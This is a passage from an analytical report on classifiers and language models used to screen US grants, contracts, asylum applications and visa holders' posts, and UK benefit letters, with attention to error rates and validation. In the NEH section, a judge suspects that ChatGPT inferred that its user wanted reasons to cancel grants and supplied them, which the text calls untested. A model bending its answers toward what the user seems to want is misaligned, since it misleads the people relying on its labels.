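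Reviewers compared the original and edited summaries of 70 projects that no longer named the population. The edits recast an aim or another main element of the study that concerned the population in 49 summaries, changed only the wording in 20, and rewrote the whole summary in one. Taken by themselves, 63 of the 70 edited summaries no longer met NIH's definition of minority-health research, so the software had mostly classified the new text correctly. Hand coders who saw only that text would have agreed with the software, and the classifier would have passed the usual validation test.

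It is much harder to tell whether the research changed too. Xie and colleagues examined 17 projects that had lost the category although earlier trials or articles showed that they studied a minority population. For 10 of the 17, two reviewers agreed that later public records still showed research on that population. But the reviewers often disagreed on this question, and some of the later articles reported work done before 2025. In a separate comparison, 7 of 45 trials linked to edited summaries had dropped the population from their entry criteria, compared with 5 of 105 trials linked to unchanged summaries. That difference could be due to chance, or some researchers may have changed whom they studied.

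The edits also distorted the spending totals. In the awards that Xie and colleagues analysed, spending in the minority-health category fell by $554 million. More than a fifth of that fall, $125 million in 2024 spending, came from continuing projects that lost the category after the name was removed from their summaries. Readers of the published figures could easily mistake this part of the fall for a withdrawal of funding.

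Rewording did not protect every kind of project. Grant Witness, an independent database, recorded 47% of NIH awards that named sexual and gender minorities as terminated at some point, compared with 5% of all awards, although it listed most of the 47% as possibly reinstated later. The gap was still 38 percentage points after Xie and colleagues adjusted for the number of listed terms, the NIH institute and the type of award. They infer that these awards were targeted because of the population they named. If so, counting keywords would be a poor way to predict which grants were at risk.

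Researchers had reacted similarly two decades earlier. In 2003, members of Congress challenged NIH grants for research on sexual behaviour, and NIH received a list of more than 250 grants, which the scientists believed had been compiled by keyword search. NIH reviewed every grant on the list and cancelled none. In a survey that Joanna Kempner published in 2008, about half of the investigators said they had since removed "red flag" words from titles and abstracts, often on the advice of NIH staff, and 17 per cent said they had dropped studies. Xie and colleagues, who summarise the survey, note that once these words had been removed, keyword searches could no longer show whether funding for such research had fallen.

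Grant writers also add words when funders reward them. The share of new NIH awards containing one of the 235 terms rose from 6.4% in 2015 to 15.8% in 2024, with a similar rise among the same investigators over time. At the NSF, the share rose from 29% in 2015–2019 to 38% in 2023–2024. The Senate report, using its own list, found a far steeper rise, from 0.29% of NSF grants starting in 2021 to 27% of those starting in 2024. The two lists are not directly comparable, but the staff should have checked whether grant descriptions had changed in length or style before attributing a ninetyfold rise in three years to a change in the research.

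### Why an old benchmark expires

Even if an agency validates a keyword list properly, the measured error rates may be out of date a year later. For example, suppose the earlier classifier, with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 10%, screens 10,000 grants, 500 of which promote DEI. Once applicants know about the list, some remove every listed term without changing their projects or their stated aims. This can lower recall if their projects promote DEI, or the false positive rate if they don't.

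| | Before anyone rewords | 60% of wrongly flagged and 20% of correctly flagged projects reword | 20% of wrongly flagged and 60% of correctly flagged projects reword |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct flags | 450 | 360 | 180 |
| Wrong flags | 950 | 380 | 760 |
| Precision | 32% | 49% | 19% |
| Recall | 90% | 72% | 36% |

The middle column is roughly the result NIH intended, since its guidance called for edits to awards that did not support DEI activities. The last column shows what an agency should worry about if the people it is looking for adapt fastest. The old benchmark would show a recall of 90% in every case, because its documents were written before anyone had a reason to reword them.

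Coding a new random sample of flagged and unflagged grants would update the error rates, but the labels would describe only the new text. If researchers have also rewritten their stated aims, as in most of the edits that Xie and colleagues reviewed, a codebook based on stated aims will correctly place those projects outside the category, even if the work has not changed.

To tell whether the research changed or only its description did, an agency has to keep earlier versions of the description and compare them with records that the screening didn't affect, such as trial enrolment. NIH's public database doesn't keep the earlier text or the dates of edits, and only 2% of the new awards that Xie and colleagues examined had linked trials with published enrolment figures.

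## Language models used to select grants and contracts for cancellation

The public record is much fuller for the cancellations at the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency that funds scholarship, archives and museums, than for the NIH tool, because grantees sued and obtained the evidence. The government first gave the court 27 documents as its complete record of the decision, none of which mentioned keyword searches or AI. After the judge ordered a wider search, the government produced about 3,700 more, including the spreadsheets with ChatGPT's answers. Judge McMahon relied on these documents and on sworn testimony in the 7 May 2026 ruling.

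### From staff ratings to termination letters

In January 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to end DEI grants as far as the law allowed. The order did not define DEI, according to the American Council of Learned Societies' *Memorandum in Support of Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), a brief for one group of plaintiffs. Staff at the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) reviewed the grants awarded since President Biden took office and rated each one "high", "medium", "low" or "N/A" for how strongly it promoted DEI or other targeted subjects, such as "gender ideology".

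Two members of DOGE, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, met the agency's leaders on 12 March. Neither had worked in government, managed grants or judged humanities projects before. Fox had already run his keyword list over the grant descriptions and sorted grants into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants", labels he admitted were subjective. He says he later discarded this list.

The next day, the agency sent the two men its staff's ratings. Fox wanted to find more grants to cancel, so he turned to those that staff had rated N/A. He submitted 1,162 descriptions to ChatGPT, asking whether each related "at all" to DEI. Each answer had to be under 120 characters and begin with "Yes" or "No", followed by an explanation. The prompt did not define "DEI", and Fox testified that he did not know how the model interpreted it.

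ChatGPT received only the short descriptions of the grants, which *DOGE’s AI tool leads to sweeping humanities cuts* (Schuessler, 2026) contrasts with a close look at the projects. Cavanaugh testified that he and Fox did not consult the grant applications or the projects' websites either. He considered each description a thorough account of the grant.

Fox then merged ChatGPT's answers with the staff's ratings. If staff had flagged a grant, he marked it "Yes" for DEI and noted that the agency had identified the connection. If ChatGPT had flagged it, he pasted in the model's explanation as the "DEI Rationale".

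| | Grants |
|---|---|
| Descriptions submitted to ChatGPT | 1,162 |
| Marked as DEI on the merged list | 1,057 |
| Marked for cancellation without a DEI label | about 420 |
| Total marked for cancellation | 1,477 |
| Spared | about 40 |

The figure of 1,057 includes both the grants for which ChatGPT answered "Yes" and the grants that staff had flagged. The court's opinion gives no separate count for ChatGPT.

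Michael McDonald, the agency's acting chairman, wrote to Fox on 1 April that the projects rated N/A were "harmless when it comes to promoting DEI", and recommended continuing any grant whose stated rationale showed no DEI component. He added that the decision was DOGE's. Fox and Cavanaugh rejected the recommendation. From 2 April, Fox sent termination letters with McDonald's name at the bottom.

The letters used standard wording about redirecting money to the president's agenda. They did not explain why DOGE had chosen a particular grant, so a grantee whose project ChatGPT had mislabelled could not have known there was a label to dispute. McDonald did not know ChatGPT had written the rationales, and testified that AI was not an appropriate tool for the job.

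The DEI label made less difference than the effort spent on it would suggest. Cavanaugh testified that no grant related to DEI could be on the list to keep. But about 420 (91%) of the roughly 460 grants without a DEI label were also on the list to cancel, so even a correct "No" from ChatGPT gave a grant only about a one in eleven chance of being kept. McDonald understood the aim to be a "clean slate", with as few grants as possible left over from the Biden administration.

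### What ChatGPT labelled as DEI

These are some of the projects for which ChatGPT answered "Yes":

| Project | ChatGPT's reason, in brief |
|---|---|
| A history of how the plastics industry got cities to change their building and waste rules | The industry influenced officials and affected those rules |
| Digitising flap books, which have movable parts, from a medical library | It fills a gap and promotes inclusivity in digitisation |
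| An edition of the surviving inscribed laws of classical Rome | It contributes to understanding Roman history and law |
| Preserving recordings of Boston Pops concerts from 1958 to 1979 | Sharing cultural heritage promotes DEI |
| A documentary about the Colfax Massacre of 1873, in which Black people were the victims | The event had a major effect on Black civil rights |
| Discussions of Chinese American veterans' experiences | Recognising their contributions is in line with DEI |

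The model's reason for the plastics project does not mention any social group. It also breaks two instructions in the prompt that the council's brief quotes in full. It exceeds the length limit, at more than 170 characters, and it contains the phrase "this description", which Fox had told the model not to use. Either the model did not follow the instructions or Fox used a different prompt to get this answer. An agency that wanted to reproduce its labels would need to know which of these happened.

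Some of the other mistakes resemble those made by keyword matching. A whaling museum described its planned exhibition as "inclusive", apparently meaning that it would suit all visitors, and ChatGPT connected the word to DEI. For the flap books, ChatGPT introduced the word "inclusivity" itself, and McDonald testified that its explanation mischaracterised the project.

ChatGPT answered "Yes" for a study of China's persecution of the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim ethnic group, apparently because the study concerned an ethnic and religious minority. This answer is harder to call a mistake by the model. McMahon finds it difficult to reconcile with both American parties' long-standing condemnation of that persecution. But the study does relate to diversity in a broad sense, and Fox had asked only whether it related to DEI "at all". That question was too broad to identify projects that promote DEI, so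 a reasonable answer could still lead to a project being cancelled for no good reason.

McMahon also suspects that ChatGPT inferred from the repeated requests that Fox wanted reasons to cancel grants, and supplied them. This is possible but untested, and the model did answer "No" for some projects. A simple test would be to submit the same descriptions and ask instead whether each project has nothing to do with DEI. If many projects got a "Yes" to both questions, the wording was influencing the labels.

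### Four meanings of one label

The process had no settled definition of a DEI grant. The president's order called for a list of grantees that had received money to "provide or advance" DEI, staff rated how much each project promoted it, and ChatGPT classified projects by whether they related to it at all. When a lawyer asked why the Colfax documentary counted, Fox replied that it was "focused on a singular race".

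The documentary fits Fox's definition. Under the prairie grant's rule about stated aims, a film about a historical massacre would probably fall outside the category. McDonald also did not think the documentary was DEI. He and Fox disagreed about the concept, in Adcock and Collier's terms, so comparing labels could not have resolved their disagreement.

The plastics history is different because it doesn't plausibly fit any of the four definitions. Its label is therefore a measurement error, which DOGE could have found without first settling what DEI means. Two people reading the explanations alongside the descriptions would have caught many such errors.

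The prompt didn't define "DEI", so the agency's lawyers had no definition to object to. Writing a codebook would have exposed the disagreement before anyone lost a grant, because Fox would have had to write down that a project counts as DEI if it concerns a single race, and the lawyers could have objected to that rule.

### An unused benchmark

DOGE had something close to a benchmark, because NEH staff had already rated the grants. Staff worked from the same undefined terms in the president's order, and the court record gives no figure for how often two of them would have agreed. But they knew the field, and their scale separated strong cases from doubtful ones.

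Each "Yes" from ChatGPT about a grant rated N/A conflicted with that benchmark. A researcher would count these conflicts and read a sample of them to find out which answer was correct. Fox accepted ChatGPT's answers and added the grants to the list. He also marked grants as "Yes" when staff had rated them only "low" or "medium", which discarded the scale's distinctions between levels.

Combining the grants flagged by either of two classifiers into one list produces more wrong flags than using one classifier alone. If staff and ChatGPT each wrongly flagged 10% of the grants outside the category, and their mistakes were independent, the combined list would wrongly include 19% of those grants.

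ChatGPT was also classifying the grants least likely to be targets. Suppose 5% of the 1,162 projects, or 58, were targets that staff had overlooked. A classifier with the earlier example's 90% recall and 10% false positive rate would find 52 of them and wrongly flag 110 other projects. ChatGPT's actual error rates are unknown, but its false positive rate could easily have been higher because Fox's question was so broad.

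### An expert's disagreement under oath

The closest thing to an expert check came ten months later, when the plaintiffs' lawyers questioned McDonald. He disputed DEI's involvement in at least five grants, including the flap books, the Colfax documentary, a project to digitise African American newspapers and a Holocaust education programme at a Catholic university. His answers are more persuasive because he had worked at the agency for more than 20 years and was testifying for the side that had cancelled the grants.

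McDonald's testimony shows that the list contained errors, at least on his understanding of DEI, but not how common they were, because the lawyers chose the examples. Even if 95% of the 1,057 DEI labels had been correct, about 53 would have been wrong, more than enough for a day of questions. The examples in the court's opinion don't show how common errors were either, since McMahon chose several of them to illustrate how incoherent the labels could be.

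McDonald's email of 1 April is better evidence on that question because he wrote it before anyone had sued and it covered the N/A projects as a group. It still isn't a measurement, because he was largely repeating his staff's ratings and had an interest in protecting his agency's work.

A proper estimate would take little effort. ACLS (2026), the council's web page on the case, lists the spreadsheet of 1,162 descriptions among the discovery documents. Anyone could draw 100 of the "Yes" answers at random and have two people label the descriptions under a written definition, without seeing ChatGPT's explanations. The margin of error would be about the same as in Alexander's check of the Senate list.

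### Consistency and the treatment of groups

The court record includes two similar projects that ChatGPT labeled differently. It does not mention any test of whether rewording the prompt changed the labels.

One project was the series of discussions about Chinese American veterans, covering wars from the Second World War to Afghanistan. The other, in West Texas, brought veterans and serving troops together to discuss literature about war, and held separate forums on it for the wider community. ChatGPT answered "Yes" to the first and "No" to the second, with the explanation that the second "focuses on veterans". McMahon saw no difference in waste or merit between them, and concluded that the first was marked for termination because of the veterans' ethnicity.

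The comparison is strong because ChatGPT's explanation for the "Yes" refers to Chinese American veterans. But the projects also differed in other ways, since one was meant to honour the participants' service and the other was built around reading. A cleaner test would change only the ethnicity in a single description.

Such a test might have been unnecessary here. In hundreds of cases, according to McMahon, ChatGPT's explanation showed that it had answered "Yes" solely because of a race, sex or other protected trait. It gave as reasons, for example, that a biography was about a Black lawyer and that a project would restore the legacy of "a marginalized woman writer". Fox's keyword list had the same slant. It included "gay" and "BIPOC" (Black, Indigenous and people of colour) but not "white" or "heterosexual", as the council noted in its brief. When asked, Fox said he had not done anything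 to stop ChatGPT from discriminating by race.

McMahon also notes that none of the spared grants concerned Indigenous Americans, while several concerned Western European subjects such as Victorian poets and a German theologian. This pattern is weaker evidence than the explanations are, because only about 40 grants were spared. If 5% of all grants had concerned Indigenous Americans, a random choice of 40 would have included none about 13% of the time (0.95^40).

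Comparing error rates between groups would have missed much of this, because the labels on Black history projects were mostly correct under Fox's definition.

### The government's defence

The government argued that the court couldn't hear the case because disputes over grants are contract disputes, which belong in the Court of Federal Claims. McMahon rejected this argument because the grantees were relying on the Constitution and on limits to DOGE's authority, rather than asking the court to enforce the terms of their grants.

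On the merits, the government argued that a new administration may set new priorities and does not have to subsidise every kind of speech. It relied on cases such as *Rust v. Sullivan*, in which the Supreme Court allowed limits on what federally funded family-planning projects could say about abortion. It also said that McDonald had made the final decisions, as he testified, and that DOGE had only advised him.

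The government denied that it had sorted grants by race or any other protected trait. It argued that the court should therefore ask only whether the cancellations had a rational connection to a legitimate goal, such as rewarding merit or reducing waste. It added that if grants had been sorted by viewpoint, ChatGPT had done it. Fox described the model's answers as an "intermediary step".

This last argument might have had some force if Fox had used ChatGPT's answers to decide which grants to read more closely. An official who finds possible cases with a crude tool and then judges each one carefully is responsible for the judgment, and the tool's mistakes may do little damage. But neither Fox nor the government could name any grant that he had decided not to cancel after reading ChatGPT's "Yes" and disagreeing with it. Fox also testified that he agreed with several of the labels the lawyers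 showed him. McMahon concluded that the classifications were the government's own and called ChatGPT its "chosen instrument".

### Three grounds that accuracy could not remove

McMahon held the cancellations unlawful on three separate grounds.

McMahon first found that the cancellations violated free speech. NEH grants support scholars' own speech rather than the government's, and DOGE cancelled them because it thought they expressed a disfavoured view. The officials in *Rust* were enforcing a limit that Congress had written into the law, but Congress set no such limit for the NEH and told it to give "particular regard" to scholars and institutions that have traditionally been underrepresented. McMahon found a second free speech violation because grants were cancelled for their association with the Biden administration. A new administration may still set lawful priorities for future grants.

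The second ground was equal protection. The government had used race, ethnicity, religion, sex and other protected traits to choose which grants to cancel. McMahon found that it could not justify this even under the lenient test it had proposed, since a project about Black civil rights is not wasteful merely because it concerns Black people.

The third was that DOGE had no authority over the agency's grants, because Congress had given control of them to the agency's chairperson. McDonald's email telling Fox "it's your decision" carried more weight than his later testimony that he had made the final decision himself.

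A perfect classifier would not have fixed the first and third problems. If ChatGPT had identified every project that promotes DEI and no others, DOGE would have selected grants by viewpoint more accurately, but it would still have had no power to cancel them. Most of the grants not labeled as DEI would have been cancelled anyway because they were left over from the previous administration.

On equal protection, a codebook based on stated aims would have excluded the Colfax documentary and many other histories of minority groups, so fewer projects would have been cancelled because of whom they studied. But that improvement would have come from choosing a different construct, whereas applying Fox's definition more accurately would have made the discrimination more consistent.

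The accuracy of the labels came up in an argument about whether the grantees could sue as a group. The government said the court would have to examine each grant to see whether the DEI label was right. McMahon replied that many labels were obviously wrong, but that it "did not matter whether the characterization was correct", because the injury came from cancelling grants based on the label.

The ruling therefore does not establish that agencies must validate a language model before using it. The plaintiffs also claimed that cancelling grants in bulk, without considering each one, was "arbitrary and capricious". The quality of the screening would have been more relevant under that standard, but McMahon did not decide the claim, partly because recent Supreme Court orders had left it unclear which court could hear it.

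McMahon ordered the government to rescind the termination letters and barred it from cancelling the grants again on the same grounds. The order did not require immediate payment. Because it is a trial court decision, it doesn't bind judges in other cases, who may give the government more room to decide which grants to fund.

### A script for Veterans Affairs contracts

DOGE gave a language model more detailed instructions at the Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals for veterans and pays them benefits. In early 2025, the engineer Sahil Lavingia wrote a script that used a model to decide which of the department's contracts to label "munchable", meaning that the department could do without them. ProPublica obtained the script and published its prompts that June.

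The prompts listed direct care, such as bedside nursing, as work to keep, along with necessary consultants whom the department could not replace with its own staff. "Munchable" work included DEI contracts, services that the department's employees could easily take over, and work several layers removed from veterans' care.

These rules come closer to a codebook than anything in Fox's prompt, and someone who disagreed with a label could at least point to the rule behind it. But some of the rules required facts that a contract rarely contains. A model that sees only the contract can only guess whether hospital employees could take over the maintenance of a machine, because that depends on who works there, what they can do and how busy they are.

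The script gave the model only about the first 10,000 characters of each contract, a few pages of text, although the details of the work may come later in a long document. The model's output also listed more than a thousand contracts as worth $34 million each, when some were worth as little as $35,000. This error was easy to catch because the government keeps records of what it pays, and a thousand identical values should have looked suspicious.

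The script flagged more than 2,000 contracts. ProPublica confirmed that the department had cancelled at least two dozen of them, including one for maintaining a gene-sequencing machine used in cancer research. That example shows the harm a wrong flag could do, but ProPublica didn't establish how many flags were wrong or how many cancellations the script caused. Lavingia acknowledged that there were mistakes and said that nobody should run the code and simply follow its output. The department defended its review of contracts as common sense.

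Fox's prompt did not specify which of the four meanings of DEI ChatGPT should apply, and giving the model more text to classify would not have fixed that. Lavingia's script described its target in some detail but left out much of the information the model needed to recognise it. Providing the full contract, along with staffing and payment records, would have solved part of this second problem, and newer models can read far longer documents.

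### Screening at the health department

The Department of Health and Human Services has described a more cautious arrangement in its inventory of AI uses, which WIRED reported on in February 2026. The department's Administration for Children and Families uses tools from Palantir and Credal AI to check grants and applications against the president's orders on DEI and "gender ideology". The tools produce initial flags, and staff do the final review.

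If staff read the full application and are free to disagree, this is a much better design than Fox's. Whether it works in practice depends on whether they reject the mistaken flags. With the earlier classifier, whose precision was 32%, careful reviewers would reject about two flags in three. If they reject almost none, either the new classifier is far more accurate or they are approving its mistakes. The department could find out which by mixing some unflagged applications with the flagged ones, hiding the flags from the reviewers, and comparing their decisions with the software's.

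## Screening of benefit claims and of speech

A letter to a benefits office may come from someone who is ill, about to lose their home or writing in a second language, and a friend or adviser may have written it for them. Most grant applicants, by contrast, are professionals who know that a funder will judge their words. Screening can also serve a different purpose, as when the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses text classifiers to find claimants who may need urgent help. Missing someone who needs help is then usually a worse mistake than flagging someone who doesn't.

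### Claimants at risk of harm

DWP has published records of two such classifiers. *Urgent Journal Messages* covers online messages from people on Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age. *Whitemail Insights and Vulnerability Scanner* covers paper letters that don't follow a standard form.

| | Online messages | Paper letters |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | About 2 million a month | About 25,000 a day |
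| Category sought | Possible risk of harm | Possible vulnerability, under eight themes such as suicide and domestic abuse |
| Classifier | Logistic regression on words and phrases | BART, a small language model |
| What follows a flag | The message shows up in red on the case manager's screen | Staff get a daily list and decide whether to act |
| Accuracy figures in the record | Precision 15.3%, recall 79.7% (2024) | None |
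| Error rates by group in the record | None | None |

The DWP's most senior official told a parliamentary committee that such tools would help it support vulnerable people by "identifying serious harm risks", according to PublicTechnology's *DWP deploys algorithm for UC journals to detect risk of harm* (2025). Staff used to flag online messages by hand, which took more than 24 hours. The Guardian reported that human readers needed weeks to do what the letter tool does in a day. Neither tool decides whether someone receives a benefit, and staff still deal with everything the tools don't flag.

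A precision of 15.3% may be sensible here, though it would be disastrous for stopping payments. Staff had marked about 1% of the 5.4 million messages used to develop the model as urgent. If the same share of the 2 million monthly messages is urgent, the model flags about 104,000 a month, of which 16,000 are urgent, and misses another 4,000. A case manager has to open six or seven flagged messages to find an urgent one, but someone would have had to read them all anyway. By the rule given earlier, a list with this precision is worth having if a miss is more than about 5.5 times as bad as a wrong flag, which it surely is when someone may be suicidal. The 4,000 people whose urgent messages are missed still get a reply, though they may wait behind people whose messages were wrongly flagged.

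The recall figure is uncertain. The support staff who labelled the development data checked only messages that contained particular keywords, and DWP acknowledges that urgent messages without those words may count as non-urgent in the data. If the 2024 figures were calculated from similar labels, true recall could be well below 79.7%. True precision could also be higher than reported, because a correct flag on an urgent message without the keywords would count as an error.

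Finding out would take a lot of reading because, on the figures above, 1,000 unflagged messages chosen at random would include only about two urgent ones. The department would do better to sample more heavily among messages that scored just below the cut-off, then weight the results.

The model may also work less well for some claimants. The department lists non-standard spelling as a risk, and its data cleaning removes emojis and very rare words, which probably include many misspellings of important words. A claimant might write "cant do this anymore" where an adviser would write that a client "reports suicidal ideation". The department could compare recall for messages with many spelling errors and messages with few, without knowing anything else about the senders.

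The letter scanner instead uses BART to estimate, for each theme, whether a letter implies a sentence such as "This person is homeless". This needs no labelled examples, but the department still has to check that it works on claimants' letters. DWP says that developers tested it on at least 15 synthetic documents per theme, some publicly available examples and two redacted real letters, and that it "performed without failure". Even if the 15 documents had been a random sample of real letters, a perfect score would rule out only error rates above about 18% for that theme.

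Synthetic letters are probably also easier to classify. DWP slides about the scanner show a letter written by a generative model. It thanks staff for their "dedication and hard work" and looks forward to "a more just and equitable society". Most people who can't pay the rent don't write like that. The slides show the scanner's answer as "Yes (91% confidence)", which is the model's own probability for one invented letter, not an accuracy rate.

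After the scanner went into use, staff reviewed its output daily and adjusted its cut-offs. The department reports that precision improved, but gives no numbers. If staff looked only at flagged letters, they could have raised precision by flagging fewer, without noticing that recall had fallen. The system also removes personal data and protected characteristics before BART processes a letter. Disability is a protected characteristic in British law, so thorough redaction could delete the reason someone needs help.

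Claimants whom the scanner misses are unlikely to complain, because they see no sign that it missed them. As of January 2025, the department had not told claimants that AI was processing their letters, according to a Guardian story reposted in Beoinfo's *'Serious concerns' about DWP's use of AI to read correspondence* (2025). The department published its record of the tool that November.

### Scoring claims without reading them

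Critics often discuss these classifiers together with fraud models, which mostly score structured data such as dates, amounts and past claims. The department's model for Universal Credit advances, which are early payments to new claimants, is one of these fraud models. Public Law Project, a legal charity, objected in *DWP's annual report leaves many questions about AI and automation unanswered* that the department had announced reassuring results from a fairness analysis of the model but withheld the details because it said they would help fraudsters. Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions' Rights at Risk* complains that the department has refused to disclose even which coding languages it uses.

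Evidence of bias in a fraud model would not show that the letter scanner is biased, or vice versa. The two kinds of system also need different tests, because investigators can check a suspected fraud against bank records, while checking a vulnerability flag requires talking to the claimant. The department's argument for secrecy is weaker for the scanner, since someone who learned how it works could gain little more than a quicker reply.

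Language models have so far played a smaller part in the department's decisions about money than the publicity might suggest. *DWP AI*, a commentary on documents released under freedom of information law, reports that the department halted Aigent, a trial meant to speed up decisions on a disability benefit.

If an agency used a classifier to sort disability claims, it could test some of the labels against facts. A tribunal can hear medical evidence about whether someone can wash or dress without help, but no panel can check the label "promotes DEI" that way. Only people who were refused have a reason to appeal, though, and the most ill may not manage it. Appeals would therefore miss some of the wrong refusals and all of the wrong approvals.

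### Shared passages in asylum applications

US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), which decides many asylum claims, compares applicants' written accounts with one another. ACT-IAC's *Asylum Text Analytics (ATA)* describes a machine learning system for finding "plagiarism-based fraud". Alma's *What Employers Should Know About USCIS's Use of Artificial Intelligence* describes a related model that detects similar sentences across humanitarian applications. The model's stated purpose is to help officers notice possible fraud or threats to security and public safety. Officers may review the patterns it highlights, but the model makes no decisions.

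Anyone can put two applications side by side and check whether they share a passage, but it is much harder to tell whether the shared passage is a sign of fraud. The applicants may have copied an invented story, but they may also have used the same lawyer or interpreter, or fled the same attack. Dozens of NSF grants matched the Senate's keyword list for a similarly innocent reason: they all contained the same text from the funding programme.

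The number of comparisons makes coincidences likely. Among 100,000 applications there are about 5 billion pairs. If one unrelated pair in a million happened to contain a suspiciously similar sentence, the system would find 5,000 such pairs. People who write in a second language with a limited vocabulary, or through the same few translators, would probably produce a disproportionate number of these pairs. In December 2024, members of Congress asked how the programme deals with narratives from non-native English speakers (Office of Rep. Grijalva, 2024).

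Talking Politics Online (2023) argues that the system has little empirical foundation in linguistics or anthropology. This objection is strong against judging truthfulness from a person's language, but weaker against searching for copied text, which needs no theory of credibility. USCIS needs evidence about whether copying indicates fraud. It could take a random sample of matched applications, establish who prepared each one, and count how many are shown to be fraudulent by evidence other than the match. The officers who judge that evidence should not know about the match, because their suspicion could make the system look more accurate than it is.

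Unlike a grantee accused of promoting DEI, an asylum applicant can answer the suspicion raised by matching text with facts, such as the name of the interpreter who supplied the wording, but only if an officer mentions the match. An uncorrected wrong flag is far more harmful here than in grant screening, because a wrongly refused applicant could be sent back to persecution.

### Visa holders and their posts

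In January 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to protect Americans from foreigners who plan terrorist attacks or "espouse hateful ideology", and to ensure that foreigners already in the country do not "bear hostile attitudes" toward its culture or government. A second order called for action against antisemitic harassment and violence, which it said had reached unprecedented levels after Hamas attacked Israel in October 2023. These are the government's main reasons for looking at what visa holders and applicants post.

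Litigants dispute how much of the government's screening of speech is automated. Three trade unions, UAW, CWA and AFT, allege in their *Supplemented Amended Complaint* (2026) that the government uses AI to search for disfavoured opinions. They rely partly on a press report that the State Department was using AI to help review the accounts of tens of thousands of foreign students, under an initiative called "Catch and Revoke". The government's lawyers, Clayton and Jude, reply in their *Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026) that the unions have combined separate activities by different agencies, which use different technologies for different purposes, into one imaginary programme.

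The government acknowledges that it screens social media. A State Department cable of March 2025 told consular officers to refer certain student and exchange visa applicants for a mandatory check, and the department later extended the checks to all student and exchange applicants and some skilled workers. Clayton and Jude stress that under the cable a post may only "open lines of inquiry", and that officers may not revoke a visa on suspicion alone. USCIS reported 12,502 individual social media checks in the 2025 financial year. The lawyers say the unions identified no benefit that the agency denied as a result.

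The best-documented cases began with a list of names. U.S. District Court (2025), a ruling in a lawsuit by two academic associations, describes how leaders at the Department of Homeland Security told an intelligence office to review the people listed on Canary Mission, a website that accuses more than 5,000 named people of promoting hatred of the United States, Israel and Jews. Human analysts worked through the names and wrote reports on fewer than 5% of them. The office had so many names that it wrote reports only on people involved in protests, so that percentage does not measure the list's precision.

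The analysts had no definition of "supporting terrorist organizations". Peter Hatch, who ran the office, testified that they looked for "indicators", from statements supporting a terrorist leader to gifts of money, and left it to others to judge whether the person supported terrorism. Homeland Security then sent letters about some of these people to the State Department, which decided what to do. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Trial Evidence Reveals Concerted Effort to Deport Noncitizens for Their Political Speech*, by the plaintiffs' lawyers, says the letters mostly repeated unverified allegations from the analysts' reports.

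One of the people targeted was Rümeysa Öztürk, a student at Tufts University. According to Reason (2025), Judge William Young found no evidence that Öztürk had done more than criticise Israel, co-write an opinion article about the university's investments, and belong to an organisation that joined in the criticism. The department's analysts had tried to connect Öztürk with a student group she did not belong to. People made these mistakes, so an agency that replaces its classifier with human readers can still make serious errors if nobody defines the category.

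Other visa revocations in 2025 came from database searches rather than from reading posts. Homeland Security checked lists of foreign students against its databases and passed the matches to the State Department, which revoked any visas that were still valid. A wrong match usually means a mistaken identity or an incomplete record, neither of which a better language model would fix.

### What the courts have decided about screening

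Judges have mostly considered who can sue and which viewpoints the government may penalise, and have said little about error rates. Young ruled that the policy of deporting people for pro-Palestinian speech violated the First Amendment, and set it aside in January 2026. The Knight First Amendment Institute reports that an appeals court suspended the part of his order that would have helped the associations' members challenge changes to their immigration status.

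The government argued that the unions lacked standing, meaning they had not suffered the kind of harm that entitles someone to sue. An appeals court had rejected an earlier challenge on that ground, as Bloomberg Law's *DC Circuit Nixes Suit Over Social Media Review for Visa Seekers* (2025) reported. But on 1 October 2026, a judge let the unions' case proceed, according to EFF (2026), a digital rights group that represents them. The ruling did not decide whether the programme exists in the form the unions allege.

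A separate State Department policy again shows that accuracy does not make screening lawful. It required consular officers to look in résumés and public profiles for work in content moderation, fact-checking or research on misinformation, and allowed them to refuse or revoke visas on that basis. Whether someone has worked as a fact-checker is usually easy to establish, so officers could have applied the policy with few errors. A judge suspended it in July 2026 as viewpoint discrimination, according to Biz Legal Services' *Judge Halts Visa Denials Tied to Social Media Work* (2026).

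### Why posts are harder than abstracts

Posts, unlike grant abstracts, often aren't meant to make sense to a stranger. Someone might reply "Ah yes, our brave freedom fighters" to news of an attack on civilians. Taken literally, the reply praises the attackers, but the writer may despise them. A reader who knows the writer's other posts would probably recognise the sarcasm, but a classifier that receives only the reply has almost no evidence of it.

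Quotation causes similar problems. A historian who posts a passage from Hamas's charter, a reporter who covers a speech and a supporter who shares it may all publish the same sentence. The surrounding text distinguishes their posts, but a keyword search ignores it and a screenshot may cut it off.

Translation can remove distinctions or add false ones. Arabic speakers commonly use *shahid*, usually translated as "martyr", for civilians who die in a war, while others use it to praise people who die carrying out attacks. If a machine translates every use as "martyr" before a classifier processes the post, the classifier may mistake a mourning relative for an extremist. The weak results for Arabic in the multilingual hate speech test described earlier are another reason to measure errors separately in each language.

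Some context is unavailable to any reader. The post someone was answering may have disappeared, or the account may belong to another person with the same name. Officials may also treat the absence of public posts as evidence. In a 2025 pilot for people travelling to Harvard University, the State Department told officers to consider whether a private account or no online presence affected an applicant's credibility. Many people avoid social media for reasons unrelated to visas, and others may have locked their accounts because they heard about the screening.

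Even a classifier that coped well with all this could still produce mostly false positives if true cases were rare. The unions cite an estimate of 1.5 million foreign students in the United States. If one in 10,000 supported a terrorist organisation, a classifier with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate would correctly flag 135 students and wrongly flag about 15,000, a precision of less than 1%.

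Screening a person's whole history is harder still, because every post is another chance for a mistake. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags only one harmless post in 1,000, and each student has written 500 posts. If the errors were independent, the share of harmless students with at least one wrong flag would be

1 − 0.999^500 = 39%

or about 590,000 people. In practice, mistakes would be concentrated among people who write about the subject, such as Middle East scholars and students with family in Gaza. Fewer people would be flagged, but many of them would have several wrong flags, which an official could easily mistake for a pattern of support.

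Requiring several flags before anyone acts would help if the errors were unrelated, but it does little against a misreading that recurs whenever the same person uses the same word. To catch that kind of error, an official would have to read the posts in their original language and in context.

### Objections from 2017

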